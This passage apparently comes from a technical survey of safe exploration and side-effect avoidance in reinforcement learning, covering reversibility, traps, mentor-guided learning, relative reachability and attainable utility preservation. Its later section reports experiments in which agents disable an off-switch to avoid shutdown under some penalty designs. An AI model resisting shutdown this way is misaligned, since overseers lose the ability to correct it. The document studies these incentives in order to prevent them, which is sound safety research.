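The opposite error, a high reversibility estimate for an action that is hard to reverse, is more dangerous, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Suppose a ball starts every run on a low shelf. In one run out of 100, a gust lifts it onto a high shelf, where it nearly always stays. In the other 99, it rolls away for good. When both shelves occur in the same run, the high one almost always comes later, so the estimated reversibility of dropping the ball from the high shelf to the low one is close to 1. Yet a dropped ball has only a 1% chance of getting back up. A high estimate therefore doesn't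 show that an action is safe, though a low one is evidence that the action is hard to reverse.

### Counting returns and pricing them

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the neural network with a running average, kept for each state and action, of how often the agent returns to that state within K steps. This avoids training a network on the order of events, and the designer can raise K to allow for longer detours. However, the average still measures how often the agent does return, which may be far less often than it could. The method also adds a penalty for low reversibility and a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state after a step that turns out badly.

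The complete method reduced falls in a cliff-walking game by 99.8%, but the reversibility estimate did not contribute to this. The researchers tested each part separately:

| Method | Falls per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.21 | −400 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | −428 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −175 |
| Complete method | 0.004 | −180 |

The penalty alone made the results slightly worse, as it did in a taxi game. Sorstkins and colleagues suggest that the penalty misleads the agent when resets are common and many moves change nothing. Both games are also a poor match for a penalty on irreversible actions, because their mistakes lose many points but are easy to reverse, like the dent. A fall from the cliff loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start, and an illegal drop-off in the taxi game loses it 10 points and leaves everything else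 as it was.

An action can also be reversible in theory but too costly to reverse in practice. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget to the definition. An action is weakly reversible within a budget k if, after each possible outcome, the agent has a route back that costs at most k in the best case. It is strongly reversible within k if the agent has a plan that always brings it back at a cost of at most k.

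Their example is an agent that shops online. Each action costs 1, except returning an item that has already shipped, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1 because the agent can remove the item or, if it sells out before it is added, search again.

To undo an order that has shipped, the agent has to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 if the first attempt to add it works. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, and the agent then has to repeat the search. If adding worked half the time, the average cost would be 14, and the agent would eventually succeed with probability 1, so placing the order would be fully reversible (φ = 1) by Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition. Yet no finite budget covers the worst case, so the order is not strongly reversible within any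 k. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking such an action.

Their definition still requires a return to exactly the same state, which is often more than people need. A refund makes up for a mistaken purchase without erasing it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes: those that allow exact restoration, those that allow only compensation, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's own state from the state of the world. A language-model agent can always discard the latest part of its working text and continue from an earlier point, but doing so does not unsend an email it has sent in the meantime.

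## Catastrophe as a mistake no later learning can repair

Learning theorists judge a mistake by what the agent can still achieve afterwards, whether or not it can return to its earlier state. They worry about traps, which are mistakes that permanently worsen the best future the agent can achieve.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap exactly. It multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 per step is always worth 1, and then lets γ approach 1. An action enters a trap if its value in that limit is lower than that of another action available in the same state. In the depot world, the depot, the garden and the dent are all worth 1 in the limit, because the weight of a single penalty of 5 shrinks to zero. The pit is worth 0, so it is the only trap. The robot therefore no longer prefers the pit to the dent, as it did at γ = 0.5.

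### Two doors

In a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the robot faces two identical doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to the pit. If the robot picks the left door with probability p, it falls into the pit with probability p when the pit is on the left and 1 − p when the pit is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Over T steps, any method of choosing therefore has an expected regret of about T/2 or more in at least one of the two cases.

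A more sophisticated algorithm only changes p. Waiting outside doesn't help either, because the robot earns nothing there and sees nothing that distinguishes the doors. Kosoy uses a similar pair of mirrored environments to show that no algorithm, even one designed for just those two environments, can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T). But someone who knows the building could tell the robot which door to take.

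### What happens to an agent that tries everything

The robot at the doors makes only one choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what becomes of an agent that keeps exploring for as long as it runs. They held it to a fairly low standard, asymptotic optimality. Let h be everything that has happened so far, V\*(h) the best value that any policy could achieve from there, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, as time goes on,

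V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average gap has to vanish. The agent must meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time.

Both values are measured from the agent's current state, so a robot at the bottom of the pit counts as optimal because V\* and V are both 0 there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard dooms the agent if the true environment contains no "heaven". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the No Heaven assumption is that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever, though the agent may still receive the maximum reward from time to time. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never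 again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

One such event is the agent's own destruction. The theorem holds for any definition of destruction, so Cohen and colleagues need not choose one. They call an agent incapacitated if destruction has become inaccessible to it. A chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing, but a capable agent in the real world has many ways to destroy itself. They point out that staff at psychiatric hospitals know a pen can be enough. A capable agent with none of these means left must have lost most of its abilities.

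The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent often passes a red button but only ever presses it five times. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent must do well there too. But the agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it never presses the button a sixth time in either. Its value in the second world stays below 1 forever, although one more press would raise it to 1, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

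The same argument applies to any number of presses and to any plan that a computer could carry out. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often, including plans that might destroy it. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows, however small ε is.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and incapacitation can be harmless. If the depot and the garden both give a reward of 0.8 per step, a robot that enters the garden loses no reward. It can no longer reach the pit and be destroyed there, which counts as incapacitation.

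The agent is doomed only because it must do well in every computable world, however far-fetched. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. Agents can do the same. AIXI, for example, a theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable world, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

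Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start and switching to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the uncertain action will ever give a reward is below 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it means the agent is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

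### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. It calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits from handing over control for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it acts to maximize the reward it currently expects.

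They prove that Mentee's value eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, while the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to 0. Mentee can become independent because its initial uncertainty is finite. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would keep handing over control and would learn an infinite amount in total, which is impossible.

Mentee's mentor only has to avoid taking dangerous actions, whereas an overseer who blocks catastrophes in Atari games has to recognise such actions when the agent proposes them. A technician might never type a sequence of commands that would shut down a power grid, yet fail to see the danger if a program suggested it.

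Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. A square could contain a source of reward, which gave 1 with probability 0.75, or a trap, which gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps.

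Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee. When the mentor is not in control, Mentee may overestimate the value of an action it has never seen the mentor take, and destroy itself. The performance guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current situation.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

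Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure the danger directly. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Its payoff μ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

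which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. A payoff of 0.999 per round looks nearly perfect, and its average stays at 0.999 however long the agent runs. But the product is 37% after 1,000 rounds and 0.005% after 10,000.

Sublinear regret is therefore not enough. If an agent's regret after T rounds is √T, its average regret shrinks to 0, but its total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and in this setting the total measures the danger. Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret, meaning that the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor goes to 0 as the planned number of rounds increases. An agent with a longer run ahead of it has to be more cautious from the start, because past risks stay in the total and the shortfall cannot shrink during a run.

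An agent that asks the mentor for help in every round can match the mentor exactly, so the challenge is to ask less and less often while staying safe. Plaut and colleagues first show that no agent can do this in every world. Unless the agent keeps asking in some fixed fraction of rounds forever, there are worlds in which its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes one.

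The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section gives no information about any other. If there are a million rounds and the agent asks 1,000 times, the proof uses about 32,000 sections. The agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. If L, a limit on how quickly risk can change, is 1, each wrong guess has on average less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 2%.

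The agent fails because the mentor's rule is too complicated to learn from a few examples. For simpler rules, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to 0. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It takes the action the resulting policy proposes only if it has seen the mentor take that action on a similar input, and otherwise asks for help. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be, and the number of mistakes is limited because the rule is simple.

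The mentor's policy must belong to a class that meets one of two conditions. Both use a standard measure of complexity:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing inputs one at a time, can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. Smooth means that the inputs cannot be too concentrated in any small region.

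The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain cutoff distance" shows why smoothness matters. Rules of this form have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite if the cutoff can be any number, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs closer to the cutoff. Plaut and colleagues use a different algorithm to handle such rules in one dimension, even against an adversary, since mistakes very close to the cutoff carry little risk.

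That argument depends on local generalisation, the assumption that advice for one input remains nearly as good for a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, applying the mentor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray to a 3.1 mm spot changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. Without this assumption, Plaut and colleagues show, the positive result fails even for very simple rules. For example, the mentor might act differently only within one small interval, which the agent is unlikely to find by asking, and a single mistake there could be fatal.

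### Earning reward without resets

Avoiding catastrophe is easy for an agent that doesn't have to achieve anything, but harder for one that must also earn reward in an MDP where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the paper with the "Heaven or Hell" problem (journal version 2026), proves that an agent can do both. To Plaut and colleagues' knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with infinitely many states. Earlier results covered a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

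The proof builds the agent in three steps, which they call reductions because each one reduces a harder problem to an easier one.

1. They take an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct action after every round, and convert it into one that sees it only in a random sample of rounds.
2. They add the check for familiarity. The agent follows the algorithm in familiar states and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones, which gives it subconstant regret for catastrophes.
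3. They prove that this agent already earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any further change.

The last step is surprising because an agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward, as a parked car does. It holds because the guarantee from the second step applies to a whole family of payoff functions at once. The agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving into particular sets of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these must end up in much the same states, including the rewarding ones. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophes. Since the regret for catastrophes goes to 0, the regret in reward grows more slowly than T.

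This regret compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same state, not one who starts from the agent's current state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every step the agent spends in Hell adds to the regret. A fixed 1% chance of entering Hell at the start, when the mentor would not, adds about 0.01 per step however long the run is. Sublinear regret rules this out because the average regret per step must go to 0, but some risk remains for any particular run length T. If one number describes each state, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), which is 10% of T at 10,000 steps and 1% at 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

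The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment, and the mentor does not have to be optimal, but the theorem makes many other assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Available mentor | The agent can ask at any step, and sees the mentor's action before choosing its own |
| Consistent mentor | The mentor always takes the same action in the same state |
| Known policy class | The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's |
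| Simple policy class | The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth states |
| Local generalisation | Using the mentor's advice from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly |
| Exact distances | The agent can tell exactly how far its state is from those it has asked about |
| Full observation | The agent sees the complete state |
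| Limited rewards and actions | Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the basic theorem covers two actions, though a standard method extends it to any finite number |
| Limited spread | The states the agent visits do not spread out too quickly, because the bound on questions grows with their spread |

The algorithm also needs to know T, but a standard technique removes that requirement. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

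### Delegating to a sane mentor

Kosoy reached a similar conclusion earlier without using distances between states. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, take the next action. The mentor must be sane, which means that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least some small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. An earlier version of the theory required the best action to be the mentor's most likely one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) relaxed that assumption.

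The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, choosing likelier ones more often, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the mentor. The agent also removes hypotheses that have become very improbable, which leaves a small risk that it removes the true one.

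The agent's horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead it takes into account. Kosoy proves that the share of achievable reward the agent loses shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore means ten times as many delegations and a tenth of the loss.

Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward, and can do so even with a mediocre mentor, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor. In a world without traps, for example, a mentor who acts at random counts as sane, though an agent that always delegated to that mentor would perform badly. But Kosoy's theorem covers only a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the true world has to be among the hypotheses.

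### How much the mentor has to know

Each of these methods avoids traps by relying on a mentor who already avoids them. Kosoy's mentor must be sane in every state, including those the agent itself has caused. An engineer who is careful with familiar machines may not know which actions are safe in a reactor the agent designed.

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but then the agent may make them too. A mentor with a payoff of 0.999 per round has a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe, and an agent with the same chance has no regret. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists. A hospital can usually find an experienced surgeon to be the mentor, but humanity as a whole may have no comparable mentor.

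Local generalisation is also hard to satisfy near a point of no return. Suppose a car needs 40 m to stop, and a mentor would keep driving when 40.5 m from a wall but brake at 40 m. A car at 40 m that copied the mentor's action from half a metre further back would crash. If the boundary is sharp, no value of L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would not treat these positions as similar. That is true, but whoever designs the description, or the measure of distance, then has to know where the danger begins.

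The agent must also recognise unfamiliar states without error, which is an acknowledged major open problem. The robot alarms trained only on successful runs missed some failures, so an agent that relied on such an alarm would sometimes fail to ask for help.

### How long the long run is

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantees may be too weak to be useful for runs of a realistic length. In the 2026 theorem, the bound on the fraction of steps in which the agent asks for help shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 10% when T reaches 10^(2n+2), which is 10,000 steps for n = 1 and 10²² steps for n = 10. Describing the state of a robot with a camera takes far more than ten dimensions, and even 10²² steps, at one per second, would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

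The exponent is unfavourable because the agent must ask about points throughout the space of possible states, and the number of these points grows exponentially with n. A real agent might visit only a small part of that space and need far fewer questions than the bound allows. Plaut and colleagues also expect that an initial set of recorded data would improve the bounds considerably.

Kosoy's bound has no such exponent, but it contains the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000. Even if all the other factors were 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10¹⁶ steps before the bound on the lost share of reward fell below 10%.

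### Learning with nobody to ask

The example of the two doors shows that an agent without help cannot always learn safely, but in some worlds it can. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always decline to act, for a guaranteed reward of 0. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

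Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it always acts in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, where the worst possible loss is tolerable, and stops acting wherever the results indicate harm. Its regret is sublinear if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

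The agent can learn because the danger increases gradually, so it can infer from moderately bad results that worse ones lie further out. Liaw and Plaut show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is far from familiar ones, because the agent cannot test whether acting is beneficial without risking a huge loss. The method also needs an option that is always safe. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but after the first incision, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

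## Is every irreversible outcome a catastrophe?

A robot that enters the walled garden can never return to the depot, so it fails Moldovan and Abbeel's return test. But it earns as much reward in the garden as it did before, so by Kosoy's definition it has not entered a trap. The right verdict depends on whether irreversibility is bad in itself or only a warning sign of harm.

### Final but harmless, temporary but grave

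Nobody can reverse a vaccination, and few people would want to, because its purpose is a lasting change in the body. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette with one that breaks a vase on its shortest path across a room. Both actions are irreversible, but the second agent could have gone around the vase. Grinsztajn and colleagues, who estimate reversibility from the order of events, acknowledge that an irreversible action can permanently remove a risk, and that their penalty for such actions could become a bonus where a task calls for it.

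An agent that doesn't know which irreversible actions are harmful has a reason to avoid them all, because it can reverse a mistaken decision to wait but not a mistaken decision to act. But it can reverse a decision to wait only while the opportunity to act lasts. A vaccine, for example, has to be given before the infection, so refusing it can be as irreversible as accepting it.

A broken arm that heals is the opposite case. If the model records only whether the bone is intact, healing returns the patient to the earlier state, and the injury counts as fully reversible. It is not a trap either, because a few weeks of pain have no weight in Kosoy's long-run limit. A care robot that broke a patient's arm would therefore pass both tests, although any overseer would have stopped it. Cohen and colleagues use the same injury to describe how parents let children explore: "Breaking an arm is fine;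 breaking a neck is not." That is sensible advice about what a child can risk to learn, but the broken arm is still a harm. *Can You Undo It?* similarly argues that a software agent's action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the action's reversibility class cannot replace a judgment of severity.

### Which differences count

Strictly speaking, the patient never returns to the earlier state, because they are some weeks older and have a healed fracture. Almost no action is exactly reversible when the state is described in enough detail, so every method depends on choosing which features count.

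This is true even of software, where exact restoration should be easiest. *Can You Undo It?* tested recovery in Git, a system that stores successive versions of files, and counted a restoration as exact even if some logs and timestamps differed. In a database test, deleting a newly created table left an empty internal table behind, so the undo was good enough for most purposes but not exact. One of the paper's two authors also reviewed the draft classifications of 150 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings this produced, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

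Even reading can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks where looking at something can rule out a change they need to make later. A record of the agent's changes might not reveal this loss.

However, adding detail makes the penalty harder to set. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many real environments are chaotic, so an agent can change the later weather just by moving around. An agent penalized for every such change will do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm. This problem gets worse the better the agent can predict the details.

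### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, compares how many states the agent can still reach with how many it could have reached otherwise. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 1, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s, when the agent would otherwise have been in a baseline state s′, is

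d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The sum covers every state z, and |S| is the number of states. States that have become easier to reach do not offset those that have become harder to reach. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

One of their tests has a box in the agent's way, which the agent can push but not pull. A small room is enough to work through the idea (A is the agent, B the box, G the goal and # a wall):

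```
######
#.A###
#.B..#
##...#
###.G#
######
```

If each combination of agent and box positions counts as a state, the agent can reach 60 states from the start. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. The agent can then reach only 10 states, one for each square where it can stand. If it instead walks around and pushes the box to the right, it can still reach 47. It can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the starting state.

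Both pushes are therefore irreversible, and a penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return treats them alike. The agent takes the short route and jams the box. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of 50/60 = 0.83 for the push into the corner and 13/60 = 0.22 for the push to the right. If each move costs 1 point, the detour costs 2 points more, so it is worth taking when β × 0.62 exceeds 2, or β is above about 3.2. (This leaves out the last move, which ends the episode on either route.)

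In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with relative reachability chose the safe route and agents with the return-only penalty did not, whatever baseline they used. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) reports the same weakness in a reward for reversibility. If a task requires breaking an egg, the agent has already lost that reward, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. In a puzzle where the agent had to collect two coins, which vanished when collected, the reversibility agent also jammed both boxes. An agent rewarded for remaining able to do other tasks jammed neither. When a neural network estimated that reward rather than calculating it exactly, the agent jammed an average of 0.53 boxes per episode.

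Relative reachability measures how much reachability the agent loses, but not whether the loss matters. The depot world has four states: the depot, the ramp, the pit and the garden. A robot in either the pit or the garden can no longer reach the other three states, so with γ = 1 it gets a penalty of 0.75 in both cases.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which represent goals it might have had instead. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

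R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on extra goal i after taking action a. Dividing by the total achievable after doing nothing keeps the penalty independent of the scale of the extra rewards.

The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues assigned each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and as few as five such goals stopped an agent from jamming a crate in a corner. Their explanation is that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the one its designer left out. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to four tasks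 in SafeLife, a much larger and more chaotic set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

But with random goals, the two moves have the same expected penalty, because a goal that rewards being in the pit is as likely as one that rewards being in the garden. If the only extra goal is the robot's ordinary reward, the robot can still earn all of it in the garden but none of it in the pit. The measure then tracks harm to the robot's work, but only because the designer chose a goal that already distinguishes the two. Lindner and colleagues likewise conclude that these measures still need someone to specify which impacts are good, neutral or bad.

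### Compared with what?

Both measures compare the present state with a baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, can lead an agent to prevent changes that would have happened without it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent using relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

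Software has a similar problem. *Can You Undo It?* tested cases where someone else edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the original file undid the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. Deleting a database table the agent had created could make everything look as it did at the start, even though a colleague's new entry was gone.

The inaction baseline instead uses the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The sushi agent then has no reason to interfere, but another agent may undo its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. In the experiments, agents with several versions of this penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

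AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, so it has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it. To catch such effects, researchers compare simulations of what would follow from the action and from inaction.

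Krakovna and colleagues found a case where even this fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the simulation, the agent is penalised when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break anyway if the agent did nothing, so closing the door brings no benefit. They recommend returning to the inaction baseline and filtering the extra tasks so that the agent gains nothing by interfering, which they prove works in deterministic environments. Lindner and colleagues still consider the problem unsolved, because a good baseline would have to let the agent close the door without also encouraging it to put the vase back on the belt.

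Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A driver who lets go of the wheel on a winding road will crash, and if that crash is the baseline for comparison, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not what is safe. An agent that lets a fire burn when it could easily put it out has therefore caused no side effect. These methods measure what an agent changes, so they can miss a catastrophe that it allows.

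### Whose options?

Switching an agent off puts it in an absorbing state, where it can no longer reach other states or pursue any goal. Judged by the agent's own options, shutdown is therefore a catastrophe. But it may be the only way for people to stop a mistake, and they can often switch the agent on again. Penalising the agent for losing options can lead it to avoid shutdown, which makes it harder for people to correct it.

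Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. It could not reach its goal without doing so, so the best result was to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Every version with a penalty passed two other tests, which involved a crate and a person in the way, but they differed on the rest:

| Version | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Does not interfere with others |
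|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP counting only losses | no | yes | yes |
| AUP without simulated futures | no | yes | yes |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | no | yes | no |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | yes | yes |

Penalising only losses doesn't deter the agent from avoiding shutdown, because staying on only adds to what it can do. Full AUP penalises gains as well. Simulation matters because the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. For the goal of staying on, with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so a comparison of single steps gives a penalty of only 1. Simulating a future in which the agent never touches the switch raises the penalty to about 250.

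Krakovna and colleagues later ran a similar test in the same grid world. With the inaction baseline, they too found that agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left it alone if the penalty counted all changes. But all their agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' starting-state agents did not. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of several values of β. The starting-state version of AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but the comparison used 0.67.

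Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes only. This lets an agent help people without being penalized, but penalizing only negative changes also made AUP disable the switch.

Other work treats shutdown as a separate problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises an earlier result, the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a human's interests but is uncertain what they are. It notes that getting an agent to pursue those interests at all is a difficult open problem. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, models shutdown as an absorbing state with a reward of 0 forever. If a state that people consider catastrophic gives even a small positive reward, an agent that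 maximises reward has a reason to stay on. Nayebi therefore ranks five objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and the task itself. He weights them so that the task cannot outweigh the safety objectives. This ranking puts preserving options in general below preserving the human's ability to stop the agent. Nayebi also proves that obedience alone does not guarantee a good outcome, which still depends on the human pressing the switch when they should.

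### A price for lost options

Economists faced a similar question about land, because a developer can postpone building on a wilderness but cannot undo it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more before deciding gives preservation an extra value, now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is something to learn by waiting.

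Suppose building on a valley now is worth 10. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 18 or 0, and the planner will learn which next year. Its average value is 9, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn will build. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth 18, and otherwise build a year late for a value of 8. Waiting is worth (18 + 8)/2 = 13 on average, so building now is a mistake.

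In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes two measures of this effect. The quasi-option value is the value of learning if the valley is preserved, here 13 − 9 = 4. The other measure, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for investments, is the net value of preservation with learning, here 13 − 10 = 3.

A ban on irreversible actions would protect the valley even if building on it were worth 1,000, whereas a penalty for the lost option protects it only if building is worth no more than 13. The penalty also works sensibly for other irreversible actions, such as vaccination. If doctors already know that a vaccine is safe and useful, they would learn little by waiting, so the lost option is worth almost nothing.

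Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar price for an agent that will learn its true goal only later. If it has a probability p of learning the goal at each step, it should act as if its reward in each state were

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average achievable value

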